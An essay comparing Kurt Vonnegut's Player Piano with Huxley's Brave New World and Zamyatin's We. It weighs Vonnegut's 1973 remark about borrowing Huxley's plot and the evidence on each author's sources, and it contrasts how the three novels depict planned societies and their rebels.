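# Kurt Vonnegut's Player Piano compared with Brave New World and We

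## The three novels and Vonnegut's remark

*Player Piano* (1952) is the first novel of the American writer Kurt Vonnegut (1922–2007). It is set in a United States where automatic machines do nearly all the work, engineers and managers run the country, and most other people live on government pay for jobs that hardly need doing. Readers often compare it with two older novels about planned societies, *Brave New World* (1932), by the English writer Aldous Huxley, and *We*, which the Russian engineer and novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote in 1920 and 1921.

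Vonnegut said of *Player Piano*, "I cheerfully ripped off the plot of Brave New World," and added that Huxley had just as cheerfully ripped off the plot of Zamyatin's *We*. He made the remark to David Standish, a staff writer at *Playboy*, in an interview that the magazine published in July 1973. The interview later appeared in Vonnegut's collection *Wampeters, Foma & Granfalloons*.

Vonnegut made the remark at the end of an answer about his use of science fiction. Standish had asked what attracted him to the genre, and Vonnegut described an automatic milling machine he saw while working for General Electric, and what such machines might do to the people whose jobs they took. Standish asked whether science fiction seemed the best way to write about that. Vonnegut said there was no avoiding it, because General Electric "was science fiction", and then brought up Huxley and Zamyatin. He named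 no scene, character or idea that he had taken, and Standish did not press him before moving on to *Slaughterhouse-Five* and the bombing of Dresden.

The interview was also jokey. Vonnegut had already told Standish, in a passage about the nature of time, that everything he said was "horseshit", and he had described his books as mosaics in which every chip is a joke. The remark may still be true, but it is a throwaway line, spoken 21 years after the novel came out, and not a careful account of his sources. Standish's introduction to the interview also calls the future in *Player Piano* "a technological Brave New World", so Vonnegut was hardly confessing a secret by comparing the novel to Huxley's.

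All three novels describe a dystopia, a fictional society that the author presents as worse than the reader's own and that its rulers often believe to be ideal. Vonnegut's is also a technocracy, a society ruled by engineers, managers or scientists who justify their power by their technical competence.

### *We*

Zamyatin's We was first published in English, in Gregory Zilboorg's translation, in New York in 1924. It is set about a thousand years after the One State, which Zilboorg calls the United State, conquered the earth. The state's citizens live in a glass city behind a Green Wall that keeps out wild nature. They are called Numbers and have numbers for names. They wear uniforms, march in step and follow a Table of Hours that sets what everyone does and when. The glass makes it easy for the secret police, the Bureau of Guardians, to watch them. The head of the state is the Benefactor,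 or "Well-Doer" in Zilboorg's translation.

*We* (Zamyatin, 1921) opens with an announcement from the State newspaper. Workers will finish the *Integral* in 120 days, a spaceship that is to carry "a mathematically faultless happiness" to the inhabitants of other planets, by persuasion if possible and otherwise by force. The paper calls on all Numbers to write odes and treatises praising the State for the ship's first cargo. D-503, the mathematician in charge of building the ship, responds with a journal, which is the novel itself. He titles it *We* because he means to record what "we" think, and he sees little difference between that and what he thinks himself.

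D-503 has a lover, O-90, who visits him on assigned nights. Then he meets I-330, who breaks the law by smoking, drinking and flirting with him outside the official procedure for sexual visits. She takes him to the Ancient House, a museum and the only building in the city with opaque walls. He vows to denounce her to the Guardians but finds that he can't. He begins to dream, which the One State considers a symptom of mental illness.

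I-330 belongs to the Mephi, an underground movement that wants to destroy the Green Wall and reunite the Numbers with the world outside. She leads D-503 through tunnels under the Ancient House to meet the people who live outside, who have grown coats of fur. O-90, whom the State has judged too short to bear children, persuades D-503 to make her pregnant. When O-90 realises that she could not bear to hand the baby over to the State, I-330 has her smuggled beyond the Wall.

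The rulers respond to the unrest with the Great Operation, an X-ray treatment of the brain that removes the imagination, and make it compulsory for everyone. D-503 reports the outcome in the last entry, in a voice that is now flat and cheerful. Officials rounded up everyone without a certificate of treatment, including D-503, tied them to tables and operated. The next day he told the Benefactor everything he knew. That evening he sat beside the Benefactor and watched as torturers put I-330 under a bell, pumped out the air and revived her, then did it twice more. She said nothing. Many of the other prisoners talked after one round, and all of them are to die the following day.

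Yet the uprising is not over, and Zamyatin leaves its result open. There are corpses and wild animals in the western part of the city, and many Numbers are still in revolt. The authorities have put up a temporary wall of high-voltage waves across one avenue. D-503 writes that he hopes his side will win, corrects himself to say he is certain of it, and ends by claiming that "Reason must prevail".

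### *Brave New World*

Huxley wrote *Brave New World* in four months of 1931, and Chatto & Windus published it in London in February 1932. The novel is set in A.F. 632, or 2540 in the ordinary calendar. A.F. stands for "After Ford", a reference to the car manufacturer Henry Ford. One government, the World State, rules nearly everywhere under the motto "Community, Identity, Stability".

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) opens with a tour of the Central London Hatchery and Conditioning Centre, where technicians fertilise human eggs and grow the embryos in bottles on a conveyor. Each child belongs before birth to one of five castes, from the Alphas, who fill the leading posts, down to the Epsilons, who do the menial work. For the three lower castes, the technicians make a single egg divide into as many as 96 identical embryos. They also give lower-caste embryos less oxygen, which stunts the brain,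 and teach embryos bound for work in the tropics to dread cold. This treatment is part of conditioning, which continues after birth and whose aim, the Director of the Hatchery tells his students, is "making people like their unescapable social destiny". Children hear recordings as they sleep, and adults who still feel low can take soma, a drug that produces happiness.

Conditioning has not quite worked on Bernard Marx. He is an Alpha and a specialist in sleep-teaching, but he is too short for his caste and resents it. His one friend, Helmholtz Watson, is successful and handsome and writes propaganda verse, but increasingly suspects he could write something better. Bernard takes a young Hatchery worker, Lenina Crowne, on holiday to a Savage Reservation in New Mexico, where people still marry, give birth, grow old and worship gods. There they find Linda, a World State woman stranded years before,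 and her grown son John, who has learned most of what he knows about human feeling from a volume of Shakespeare. John's father turns out to be the Director, who has been thinking of exiling Bernard. Bernard brings mother and son back to London, where John greets the Director as his father in front of the staff. Fatherhood is an obscenity in the World State, so the staff laugh and the Director resigns.

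For a while John the Savage is a celebrity, and Bernard enjoys the attention. John wants Lenina but is appalled that she offers herself without any of the courtship he has read about, and he attacks her. Linda, who has spent her time in London drugged with soma, dies. John then tries to stop soma from being handed out to lower-caste workers, telling them he has come to free them. Helmholtz helps him destroy the rations. The workers riot, and the police calm them by spraying soma vapour.

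In chapter 16 of *Brave New World*, John, Helmholtz and Bernard wait in the study of Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe. Helmholtz takes the best armchair and jokes that this is more like a party than a trial. Bernard, frightened, picks the most uncomfortable seat in the room, hoping this will count in his favour. Mond is courteous and explains to John why the World State has castes and social control. He sums up John's reply as a demand for the right to be unhappy. Mond sends Bernard and Helmholtz to live on islands, which he considers a reward because all the interesting people go there. Helmholtz asks for the Falklands because he thinks bad weather will help his writing.

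John asks to go too, but Mond refuses because he wants to see what will happen. John moves into an abandoned lighthouse to live alone and whips himself as a penance. A film-maker secretly records this, and sightseers arrive by helicopter to demand a performance. John takes part in the orgy that follows. He hangs himself the next day, and the World State remains unchanged.

### *Player Piano*

Charles Scribner's Sons published Vonnegut's *Player Piano* in New York in August 1952. The novel (Vonnegut, 1952) takes place in Ilium, an invented city in upstate New York, ten years after a war that America won with almost no people in its factories. Managers, engineers and civil servants live in the northwest of the city, the machines are in the northeast, and almost everybody else lives south of the river in a district called Homestead. EPICAC XIV, a giant computer in Carlsbad Caverns, calculates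 how many refrigerators and other goods the economy can absorb. A man who has no income and can't do any job better than a machine must choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a government make-work body whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. When they first appear, about forty of them are standing on a bridge around a hole two feet wide while one man pats down the tar.

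Paul Proteus, aged 35, manages the Ilium Works and has the highest income in the city. His late father directed the whole country's industry. His wife Anita, once his secretary, coaches him for promotion to a bigger plant at Pittsburgh, even rehearsing his telephone calls. Paul is bored and uneasy. He keeps whisky in a desk drawer, and before he has to visit Homestead he takes off his tie and changes into an old leather jacket. Then his friend Ed Finnerty, another engineer, arrives from Washington, where he has quit a post on the National Industrial Planning Board. In a Homestead saloon the two men meet James Lasher, a minister with a degree in anthropology who serves as chaplain to the Corps. Lasher tells them that people whose culture taught them to value economic usefulness above everything have now lost any chance to be useful.

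Finnerty moves in with Lasher, but Paul acts more slowly. He secretly decides to resign, starts reading adventure novels about men who work with their hands, and asks about a neglected two-hundred-acre farm whose deed forbids any modernising. He plans to re-educate Anita gradually before he tells her. When she finds out about the farm, she wants no part of it.

By now the company suspects Lasher's circle of something serious, and Paul's superiors order him to infiltrate it. The circle is the Ghost Shirt Society, a rebel organisation named after the shirts that followers of the Native American Ghost Dance wore in 1890, believing the shirts would stop bullets. The company pretends to fire Paul to give him a motive that the rebels will believe. LitCharts' *Player Piano* points out that the company doesn't know he has already decided to quit. The rebels kidnap and drug him, then make him their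 figurehead because his name is famous. The police catch him in a raid. EBSCO's *Player Piano by Kurt Vonnegut* treats his trial as the moment when Paul, who has drifted until then, finally has to choose a side.

In a second storyline, the Shah of Bratpuhr, spiritual leader of six million people in a distant mountain country, tours America to see what he can learn from it. His guide is Ewing Halyard of the State Department. When the Shah sees road crews from his limousine, he asks who owns these slaves. Halyard explains that they are citizens, who can vote and speak freely. The Shah is delighted to learn the word "citizen" and from then on uses it to translate *Takaru*, his people's word for slave.

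Rioters free Paul, and the Ghost Shirt Society rises across the country. It takes Ilium, Salt Lake City and Oakland but fails nearly everywhere else, including Pittsburgh, Chicago and New York. The leaders in Ilium plan to seize a dozen key points with little bloodshed, then replace the automatic controls with people, one system at a time. But the crowd, much of it drunk, wrecks machinery indiscriminately, including the sewage plant. Someone proposes smashing the bakery because it is a machine too. Finnerty is trampled while arguing that the Works should stay intact until people can decide calmly which machines to keep. Government forces retake Salt Lake City and Oakland, surround Ilium and announce by loudspeaker that the city must hand over the leaders within six hours or spend six months in the ruins under blockade.

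Lasher reveals that he never expected to win. He put the odds at a thousand to one and wanted the attempt to be on record. The leaders talk themselves into using the six months to show how well people can live with almost no machines. They drive round the city to inspect it and find a happy crowd at the railway station, gathered around a vending machine for Orange-O, a soft drink that nobody could stand before the revolt. Bud Calhoun, an engineer whom the system had thrown out, is repairing it with a mechanic's help, and when it works they start on the ticket machine. A teenager comes by looking for a small electric motor. The four leaders drive to the roadblock. Paul begins a toast to a better world, thinks of the people at the station, and instead drinks "to the record" like the others. Then they walk out with their hands up.

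### What the remark leaves open

Vonnegut said in one sentence that he had borrowed from Huxley and that Huxley had borrowed from Zamyatin. Either claim could be true without the other, and Huxley denied having drawn on *We*. Whether the borrowing took place is partly a matter of dates and testimony. How much of *Player Piano* it would explain is a separate and probably harder question, because a novelist can take a plot from another book and still find the subject elsewhere. Just before he mentioned Huxley, Vonnegut had told Standish that *Player Piano* was his response to what he saw at General Electric, where engineers were looking forward to "having everything run by little boxes".

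## What the authors said about borrowing, and what they could have read

### From *We* to *Brave New World*

The claim that Huxley took his plot from Zamyatin was at least 27 years old when Vonnegut made it. George Orwell had said much the same in *Freedom and Happiness (Review of ‘We’ by Yevgeny Zamyatin)*, published in the British weekly *Tribune* on 4 January 1946. He wrote that *Brave New World* "must be partly derived from" *We*, and that as far as he knew nobody had pointed this out.

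Orwell wrote that *Brave New World* and *We* are both about the primitive human spirit rebelling against a rational, mechanised, painless world. He found the atmosphere similar and the society roughly the same, and said both stories are set about six hundred years in the future. In *We*, he wrote, people have numbers for names, nobody marries, and everyone has a ration book of pink tickets for sex. The state believes that people can't be both free and happy, so it has taken away their freedom to make them happy. Orwell called the resemblance up to this point "striking", but he thought *We* was the more relevant book, partly because he could see no reason for Huxley's castes.

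Orwell's comparison is only partly right. *Brave New World* is set about six hundred years in the future, as he says, but *We* can't take place in the twenty-sixth century, where he puts it, because the One State conquered the earth a thousand years before D-503 begins his journal. Huxley's novel has no counterpart to the glass houses or the numbers used as names. The regulated sex and the exchange of freedom for happiness are much closer. Orwell argued entirely from likeness and offered no evidence that Huxley had ever seen a copy of *We*.

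In a 1962 letter to the Zamyatin scholar Christopher Collins, Huxley denied borrowing from *We*. He said that his own novel was an answer to the utopias of H. G. Wells, and that he learned of Zamyatin's book only much later. In *Utopias, Positive and Negative* (Huxley, 1963), a talk he gave in New York in May 1962, he said he had been reading Wells's *Men Like Gods*, in which a party of English people visits a utopia of noble, naked inhabitants with advanced degrees in science. The book irritated him so much that he decided to write a "derisive parody" before he finished reading it. Once he started writing, the idea of a utopia in reverse interested him so much that he forgot about Wells's book.

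Huxley was looking back thirty years and made at least one error, dating *Men Like Gods* to 1930 instead of 1923. His talk mentions about twenty utopias, from Plato's *Republic* to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but not *We*. The omission could be taken as weak evidence that he was hiding a debt to it.

Better evidence comes from a letter Huxley wrote to a friend on 18 May 1931, while he was working on the novel. He said the book was about "the horror of Wellsian Utopia and a revolt against it". Moroz quotes the letter in *Brave New World, Intertextuality and Mieczysław Smolarski*. The letter makes it very hard to argue that Huxley invented the story about Wells later to hide a debt to Zamyatin. It doesn't settle whether he had read *We*, because a writer who wants to attack Wells can borrow from any source.

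### Where readers could find *We*

In *The Englishman from Lebedian’*, a biography of Zamyatin, Curtis (2013) dates the writing of *We* to 1919–20, slightly earlier than the usual 1920–21. It soon became clear that Zamyatin couldn't publish the novel in Soviet Russia. E. P. Dutton published Zilboorg's English translation in New York in 1924, and French and Czech translations followed.

*We* was still hard to find in Britain. Orwell had known about it for several years before he saw a copy. He never got hold of the American edition and eventually borrowed the French one, *Nous autres*. His review prompted a letter to *Tribune* from Gleb Struve, whose history of Soviet literature Orwell had consulted, and even Struve didn't know whether the Russian manuscript still existed. An émigré publisher in New York printed the full Russian text in 1952. The first edition in England came out only in 1970,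 according to The Spectator's *Rational numbers* (1970). The book wasn't published in Russia until 1988.

Orwell's difficulties count a little in Huxley's favour, since they show how easily an English writer could have missed *We*. But Huxley was living on the French Riviera when he wrote *Brave New World*, and he read French, so he certainly could have read it. The *Spectator*'s reviewer wrote as though Huxley had, saying that he owed Zamyatin less than Orwell did and was "less inclined" to give him credit, but gave no evidence of a debt.

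### Other claims on *Brave New World*

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought Huxley had copied from him in *Brave New World*. McMaster University's *Aldous Huxley to Bertrand Russell*, which draws on the university's Russell archives, recounts that Russell complained to his publisher in 1932 that the novel was "merely an expansion" of two chapters near the end of his book *The Scientific Outlook* (1931). He said the parallels were very detailed, citing the ban on Shakespeare and the drug that causes no headache. He wondered whether this was plagiarism, but his publisher talked him out of pursuing it. In public, he reviewed the novel politely and praised Huxley's "usual masterly skill".

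Russell's complaint is plausible in part, because Huxley may well have picked up ideas from his conversation. The two had known each other since the First World War, and Huxley had caricatured Russell in *Crome Yellow* (1921). Russell said decades later that the caricature voiced ideas he had once put forward as a joke at a dinner party. It's harder to see how Huxley could have based the whole novel on *The Scientific Outlook*, because he was already writing in May of the year Russell's book came out.

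The Polish science fiction writer Mieczysław Smolarski made a third claim in 1948, when he accused Huxley in an open letter of robbing two novels that Smolarski had published in the 1920s, *A City of Light* and *Mr. Hamilton's Honeymoon*. Like *Brave New World*, they have a world state that keeps people happy by making them uniform, an electric wall between civilisation and barbarism, and a love affair between a "savage" and a civilised woman. Smolarski even pointed out that his buildings had 50 floors and 20,000 inhabitants, while Huxley's had 60 floors in one place and 36 in another. The Polish critic Antoni Smuszkiewicz considered the charge in 1982 and thought that the opening chapters of *Brave New World* closely resembled *Mr. Hamilton's Honeymoon*, and that those from the sixth onwards resembled *A City of Light*. He gave no verdict and said that the question needed careful research.

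Moroz read both Polish novels alongside Huxley's and found the similarities superficial. Huxley knew no Polish, and Smolarski could point to only one translation of his own work, a Bulgarian version of a historical novel for young readers. Smolarski had also accused Huxley of stealing the phrase "darkness visible", which comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Moroz traces much of the World State to things Huxley had seen, especially in Los Angeles in 1926. Huxley's travel book from that year describes a city of jazz, revival meetings and pretty, blank-faced young women, and he visited New Mexico on the same trip. This seems a much better explanation than borrowing from untranslated Polish fiction.

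Much of *Brave New World* resembles work by Zamyatin, Russell and Smolarski alike, so a long list of likenesses doesn't prove that Huxley borrowed from any one of them. Such ideas were probably easy to find by 1931. Gray (2021), in *How Yevgeny Zamyatin shaped dystopian fiction*, accepts that Huxley was answering Wells but thinks the biologist J. B. S. Haldane influenced him more. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1924) had recommended selective breeding and growing embryos outside the body, which is where *Brave New World* begins. The Huxley scholar David Bradshaw has suggested another source, Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which includes an Americanised world state.

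### Wells as a common source

Wells matters most here because Zamyatin had studied him too. In *Imagining the Future*, Parrinder (1973) points out that Zamyatin supervised a series of Russian translations of Wells between 1918 and 1926 and published an admiring essay on him in 1922, so he was reading Wells closely while he wrote *We*. Parrinder cites the critic Mark Hillegas, who traced much of the novel's setting (the huge apartment blocks, the dictatorship, the wall that shuts out nature and the museum of old things) to three of Wells's early stories.

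Parrinder thinks this leaves out what was original in *We*. A typical early Wells story has a sensible narrator who comes back with strange news and explains it in ordinary language. Zamyatin's narrator belongs to the strange world, and his tidy mathematical prose breaks up as he loses confidence in it. Huxley didn't imitate any of that, so if he did take something from Zamyatin, it wasn't what makes *We* unusual as a piece of writing.

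Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, also traces much of what the two novels share, including the idea of a world state, to Wells. But he finds some of Huxley's details "eerily close" to Zamyatin's, above all the compulsory exchange of sexual partners. In *We* the state issues tickets for it, and in *Brave New World* children learn that "everyone belongs to everyone else". This similarity is probably the best evidence for Orwell's guess, but it doesn't show that Huxley was lying. Huxley had a documented target in Wells and several other likely sources, and he denied the debt outright, so his account is easier to believe than Orwell's.

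### From *Brave New World* to *Player Piano*

Vonnegut admitted taking the plot of Player Piano from Brave New World, which is better evidence of borrowing than anyone has that Huxley drew on We. Vonnegut knew what he had read and had no obvious reason to invent a debt. But he was speaking offhand, 21 years after the book came out, so "the plot" shouldn't be read as an exact description of what he took.

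Before he brought up Huxley, Vonnegut told Standish a little about his early reading. He said he looked at science-fiction magazines only now and then, and was shy around other science-fiction writers because they wanted to discuss thousands of stories he had never read. He read "conservative stuff": Wells, Robert Louis Stevenson and George Bernard Shaw. Some of what *Player Piano* shares with the older novels could have reached him through Wells.

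In other comments on the novel, Vonnegut stressed the place where he had worked. He told Cargas, in an interview for *The Christian Century*, that *Player Piano* was about Schenectady, the New York town where General Electric had its works. Critics took it for a fantasy of the future, he said, because they had never been there. This doesn't contradict what he told Standish. A CounterPunch profile connects the novel with both Huxley and the engineers who fascinated Vonnegut, though the connection with Huxley is the profile writer's own. Vonnegut mentions the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the novel, so he didn't hide all his sources.

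Standish, an admirer writing in 1973, says only that reviewers in 1952 reviewed the book haphazardly, because it was a first novel, and dismissed it once they saw that it looked like science fiction. Standish doesn't say whether any of them thought the plot was stolen, as they might have, so the summary doesn't help us decide how much Vonnegut owed to Huxley.

Vonnegut's claim that Huxley borrowed from Zamyatin is weaker evidence than his claim about his own borrowing. He had no special knowledge of what Huxley had read, and by 1973 he could have picked up the idea from Orwell or from any critic who agreed with Orwell. Nothing he told Standish shows when he read *We*, or even that he had read it. He could have written *Player Piano* without having read it, since he said he took the plot from Huxley.

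Vonnegut could have found *We* easily enough. Dutton, a New York publisher, brought out an English translation in 1924, so he was better placed than Orwell to read it. The *Playboy* interview spells the author's name "Eugene Zamiatin", as Dutton did. Vonnegut may have known the Dutton edition, or someone at *Playboy* may just have looked the name up. Dutton also reissued the translation in 1954, so even if Vonnegut owned a copy, he could have bought it after *Player Piano* came out.

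Vonnegut may also have absorbed something of *We* through *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which came out in 1949, while he was still at General Electric. Orwell started writing it about eight months after reviewing *We*, and Curtis says that Orwell readily acknowledged Zamyatin's contribution. Deutscher (1955) went further, saying that Orwell had borrowed the main elements of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from *We*, but he also wrongly believed that Zamyatin wrote *We* as an exile in Paris. Zamyatin didn't leave Russia until 1931.

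This route is only an inference from the dates, and Vonnegut didn't mention Orwell when he named his models. It also fits *Player Piano* rather badly. In both *We* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a man has a forbidden affair with a rebellious woman and betrays her in the end, but Paul Proteus has no such affair.

### What an author's word can prove

An author's word is good evidence of which books he knew, but much poorer evidence of how he used them. Vonnegut may have remembered a general resemblance and called it a plot. Huxley may have forgotten a book, or a conversation about one. Finding out how much the three novels share therefore requires comparing them. All three writers could have taken a world state or a ruling class of experts from Wells, so these similarities are very little evidence that they borrowed from one another. Stronger evidence would be the same events in the same order,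 or characters who play the same role in the story.

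## Who plans society and who rebels

In all three novels the planners took over after a war. The One State in *We* grew out of the Two Hundred Years' War between the city and the countryside, which only a fifth of humanity survived. In *Brave New World* the planners took over after the Nine Years' War. Mond says that once anthrax bombs were going off, people would accept anything for a quiet life, even control of their appetites. The war in *Player Piano* is much more recent, and it made the managers' reputation. When riots broke out after the soldiers came home, the authorities jailed thousands under laws against sabotage.

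### How the planning works

Zamyatin modelled the One State on scientific management, the system in which the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor timed workers' motions and prescribed the best way to make each one. D-503 considers Taylor the greatest genius of the ancient world and can't understand why people wrote whole libraries about Kant and hardly noticed Taylor. He thinks Taylor's one failing was not extending his method to all twenty-four hours of the day.

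In *We*, the One State schedules nearly the whole day through the Table of Hours, which hangs on D-503's wall. Millions of Numbers get up, start and stop work, and raise their spoons at the same moment. They also walk, attend lectures, do Taylor exercises and go to sleep together. Only two hours are free, from 16 to 17 and from 21 to 22, and D-503 hopes the State will eventually schedule those too, so that the Table covers all 86,400 seconds of the day.

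In *We*, the Sexual Department measures the hormones in each Number's blood and works out a timetable of suitable days for sex. The Number then names a partner and receives a book of pink tickets. D-503, a mathematician, justifies this by describing happiness as a fraction with bliss on top and envy underneath. If everyone has a right to everyone else, he reasons, envy falls to zero and happiness becomes infinite. He seems untroubled by the division by zero, but he admits that some people still have better noses than others, which leaves a reason for envy.

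All this regulates what people do but mostly not what they think, so the State also needs glass walls, Guardians and public executions. The rulers start operating on brains only near the end of the novel, when the timetable has failed to keep order.

Huxley's World State intervenes much earlier. Officials called Predestinators use 88 cubic metres of card index to calculate how many people of each quality it needs. They send the figures to the Fertilizers, who supply the embryos. One technician remembers having to work overtime after an earthquake in Japan.

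In *Brave New World*, bottled embryos travel along racks for 267 days at a third of a metre an hour as technicians prepare them for their jobs. Future chemical workers learn to tolerate lead and caustic soda. The technicians half-starve future rocket engineers when they are the right way up and feed them double when they are upside down, so that they will be truly happy only when standing on their heads.

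Conditioning continues in the nurseries. Eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards picture books and roses, and the Head Nurse sets off sirens and then electric shocks. After two hundred repetitions they will hate books and flowers for life. The planners make them hate books because reading might undo their conditioning, and flowers for an economic reason. The lower castes used to be taught to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the country, but they consumed nothing else there. Now children learn to hate the country and love country sports, which require equipment as well as transport.

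Conditioning also teaches people to like their own caste. A recording tells sleeping Beta children that Alphas work too hard and Gammas are stupid, and that they are glad to be Betas. They hear it 120 times a session, three times a week, for thirty months. People take soma to relieve any unhappiness that remains.

Planning in *Player Piano* is more like running a large company. After EPICAC XIV determines the number of refrigerators, headquarters sends the order to Paul. He passes it to his deputy, Lawson Shepherd, who sets the machines to make that many refrigerator backs. The machines run for a few days and then stop until the next order. If a group of lathes starts turning out bad parts, a red light comes on in the office of Paul's secretary. Morse adds in *Sensational Implications* that EPICAC determines what kinds of books people should read and which degrees universities may offer.

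The corporations are still private, but they are regulated monopolies that don't need to compete. Paul's father was the first man to direct all of them, under a title that covered industry, commerce, communications, foodstuffs and resources. The government taxes the labour of machines. When Halyard explains the arrangement to the Shah, the Shah takes it for communism, but Halyard vehemently denies this.

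In Player Piano, test scores and degrees determine people's rank. Everyone's IQ is on public record, which Lasher considers a grave mistake because revolutionaries might begin by killing everybody above 110. Even Paul's secretary and the local estate manager have doctorates. People can also lose their rank on a technicality. Halyard never met the physical education requirement for his bachelor's degree, which invalidates his doctorate as well, and by the last chapter Vonnegut calls him "Mr."

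The sorting isn't very accurate. Bud Calhoun is one of the best engineers at the Works, but when he loses his post he can't move into design because his tests show no aptitude for it. A man from the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps repairs Paul's car, which Paul can't do himself although he manages a plant full of machines.

In a foreword to the 1946 edition of *Brave New World*, Huxley listed four inventions that a government would need to make people love their servitude: better techniques of suggestion, a science of human differences for assigning everyone to the right place, a harmless substitute for alcohol, and a system of eugenics. The rulers in *Player Piano* have only the science of human differences, and a poor version of it. Huxley warned that "round pegs in square holes tend to have dangerous thoughts" and to infect other people with their discontent, and Finnerty, Lasher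 and Bud are all misfits of this kind.

Huxley's technicians produce people who want what they are going to get, and the One State's surgeons eventually remove the imagination that might lead people to want something else. The managers in *Player Piano* sort people without changing what they want. The main exception is the elite itself. Colleges teach graduates that managers and engineers belong at the top, and every summer promising men go to an island called the Meadows, where they join colour-coded teams, march and sing. Paul is given twelve blue T-shirts marked "Captain". In *We* the whole population wears uniforms and sings anthems, while in *Player Piano* it's mostly the elite.

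### Orwell's objection to the castes

In *Freedom and Happiness*, Orwell complained that Huxley gave "no clear reason" for dividing society so elaborately. The rulers weren't exploiting anyone economically, and they showed no appetite for power or cruelty. They had no strong motive for staying at the top, and life had become so pointless that Orwell found it hard to believe the society could last.

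Huxley does give a reason for the caste system, in the scene in Mond's study, and it's odd that Orwell overlooked it. John asks why the hatcheries don't make everybody an Alpha, since they can produce whatever they like. Mond laughs and says he doesn't want his throat cut. He explains that an Alpha who had to do an Epsilon's work would go mad "or start smashing things up", while an Epsilon doesn't see the work as a sacrifice.

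Mond then describes an experiment. In A.F. 473, about 160 years before the story, the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants, settled 22,000 Alphas there, and left them to run their own farms and factories. The colonists neglected the land, went on strike, ignored the laws, and schemed to get or keep the better jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 were dead, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to govern the island again. Mond concludes that the best population is shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the waterline.

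The Cyprus experiment isn't strong evidence for castes in general. The technicians had conditioned the colonists for Alpha work, so their misery in other jobs may only show that the conditioning worked. But it does answer Orwell's question. The World State has dull jobs to fill and would rather manufacture people who enjoy them than force them on people who don't.

Mond also has a motive for ruling. As a young physicist he did forbidden research, and his superiors let him choose between continuing it on an island and joining the Controllers' Council. He chose the Council, gave up science to serve other people's happiness, and sometimes regrets it. Orwell might still have found this a weak motive for a ruling class, since Mond is hardly typical of it.

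The objection has less force against *Player Piano*, because nobody there designed a lower class. Machines took most of the jobs, people with the right scores got the rest, and everybody else ended up across the river. People at the top also have ordinary reasons to want to stay there. Shepherd resents being second to Paul and reports him for letting Finnerty into the plant without an escort. He is delighted to become captain of the Green Team, even though everyone knows it's the lowest of the four. After deciding to quit, Paul lies awake and realises that he is little more than his "station in life".

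Vonnegut seems to share Orwell's doubt that such a pointless society could last. The order in *Player Piano* is only about ten years old when the novel begins, and it faces a national uprising before the end.

### The rebels

| | *We* | *Brave New World* | *Player Piano* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel | D-503, builder of the *Integral* | Two misfit Alphas and John, an outsider | Paul, manager of the Ilium Works |
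| Refuge | Wild country beyond the Green Wall | The Reservation, then a lighthouse | An old-fashioned farm |
| Foreign observer | None | John | The Shah |
| Size of revolt | Much of the city | One hospital | Cities across America |
| End | D-503 has the operation; fighting continues | Bernard and Helmholtz go into exile; John kills himself | The leaders surrender |

D-503 and Paul are both insiders whom an underground movement can use. The Mephi want D-503 because he is building the *Integral*, which they hope to seize on its trial flight, while the Ghost Shirt Society wants Paul's famous name. Both movements seem to have good contacts. I-330 tells D-503 which lecture hall he will be in before the State has assigned him there, and she knows a doctor who will certify that he was ill. Finnerty has been in Homestead less than a week when he tells Paul about Shepherd's report.

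Both men also come under pressure to inform on others. D-503 has two days to report I-330 to the Guardians and keeps putting it off. Paul's superiors want his help against Finnerty and Lasher, and he plans to stall. D-503 eventually betrays I-330 after his operation, but Paul takes the rebels' side at his trial.

*Brave New World* has no underground. Bernard mainly wants people to accept him, and Helmholtz wants something worth writing about. When John attacks the soma rations at the hospital, the 160 or so Deltas he means to free mob him, and his attack is soon over. The PinkMonkey study guide attributes this to John's "savage" idea that anybody can be free, which keeps him from seeing what conditioning has done to the Deltas. That seems right. Lasher has a much easier audience in *Player Piano*, because nobody has conditioned the people of Homestead to enjoy their lives.

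The three novels also offer different alternatives to the planned society. In *We*, a whole people lives beyond the Wall, and the Mephi find allies there. In *Brave New World*, the Reservation is almost as bad as London, and Huxley came to regard John's lack of a better choice as the novel's most serious defect. He wrote in 1946 that he would now give John a third option, a community of exiles who cooperate freely and use technology for human ends. The Ghost Shirts' original plan in *Player Piano*, to seize the automatic controls and decide calmly which machines to keep, is closer to that idea than anything in *Brave New World*.

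The estate manager lists the farm Paul wants as a refuge at eighteen thousand dollars but would take fifteen, because nobody has wanted it for almost fourteen years. Vonnegut makes fun of Paul's fantasy from the start. Paul has been reading about bargemen with enormous biceps, but when he lists what his own hands can do, he names only holding a pen, a toothbrush and a steering wheel. He tries farm work once, finds it hot, wet and smelly, and doesn't go back.

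John and the Shah both come from outside and judge what they see by the standards of another culture, John through Shakespeare and the Shah through the word *Takaru*. But John is central to *Brave New World* and dies because of what he finds there, whereas the Shah is a tourist who is last seen asleep in a trench by the roadblock. *We* has no such visitor, but D-503 addresses his journal to unknown readers on other planets and has to explain the Table of Hours to them as if he were explaining a coat to someone who had never worn one.

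### The last revolution and the drink machine

The Ghost Dancers of 1890 danced to bring back their dead and the world they had lost to white settlers. Lasher borrowed their name because he sees people losing their world again, this time to machines.

Paul doesn't ask what became of the dancers until the revolt has failed. Lasher answers that the shirts didn't stop bullets, and that those who survived gave up and became "second-rate white men". He thinks the movement still proved that their way of life was worth fighting for, whatever the odds. He had expected the Ghost Shirts to lose too, but kept quiet because saying so would have ruined what little chance they had. This was somewhat unfair to his followers, who didn't know they were fighting for a symbol. Of the leaders, only Paul seems to have wanted a better world. Finnerty is satisfied to have struck a blow at a society that had no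 comfortable place for him, and Professor von Neumann is satisfied to have watched a fascinating experiment.

In the last chapter of Vonnegut's novel, the crowd around the Orange-O machine ends Paul's hopes. The man helping Bud Calhoun repair it once fixed Paul's car. He was desperately unhappy then, but now he is smiling. He takes wire from a wrecked shoeshine machine to light up the sign, then goes to get parts for the ticket machine from a street telephone. A teenager is looking for a motor so he can build a gadget that plays the drums by itself. Paul concludes that people are already eager to recreate "the same old nightmare".

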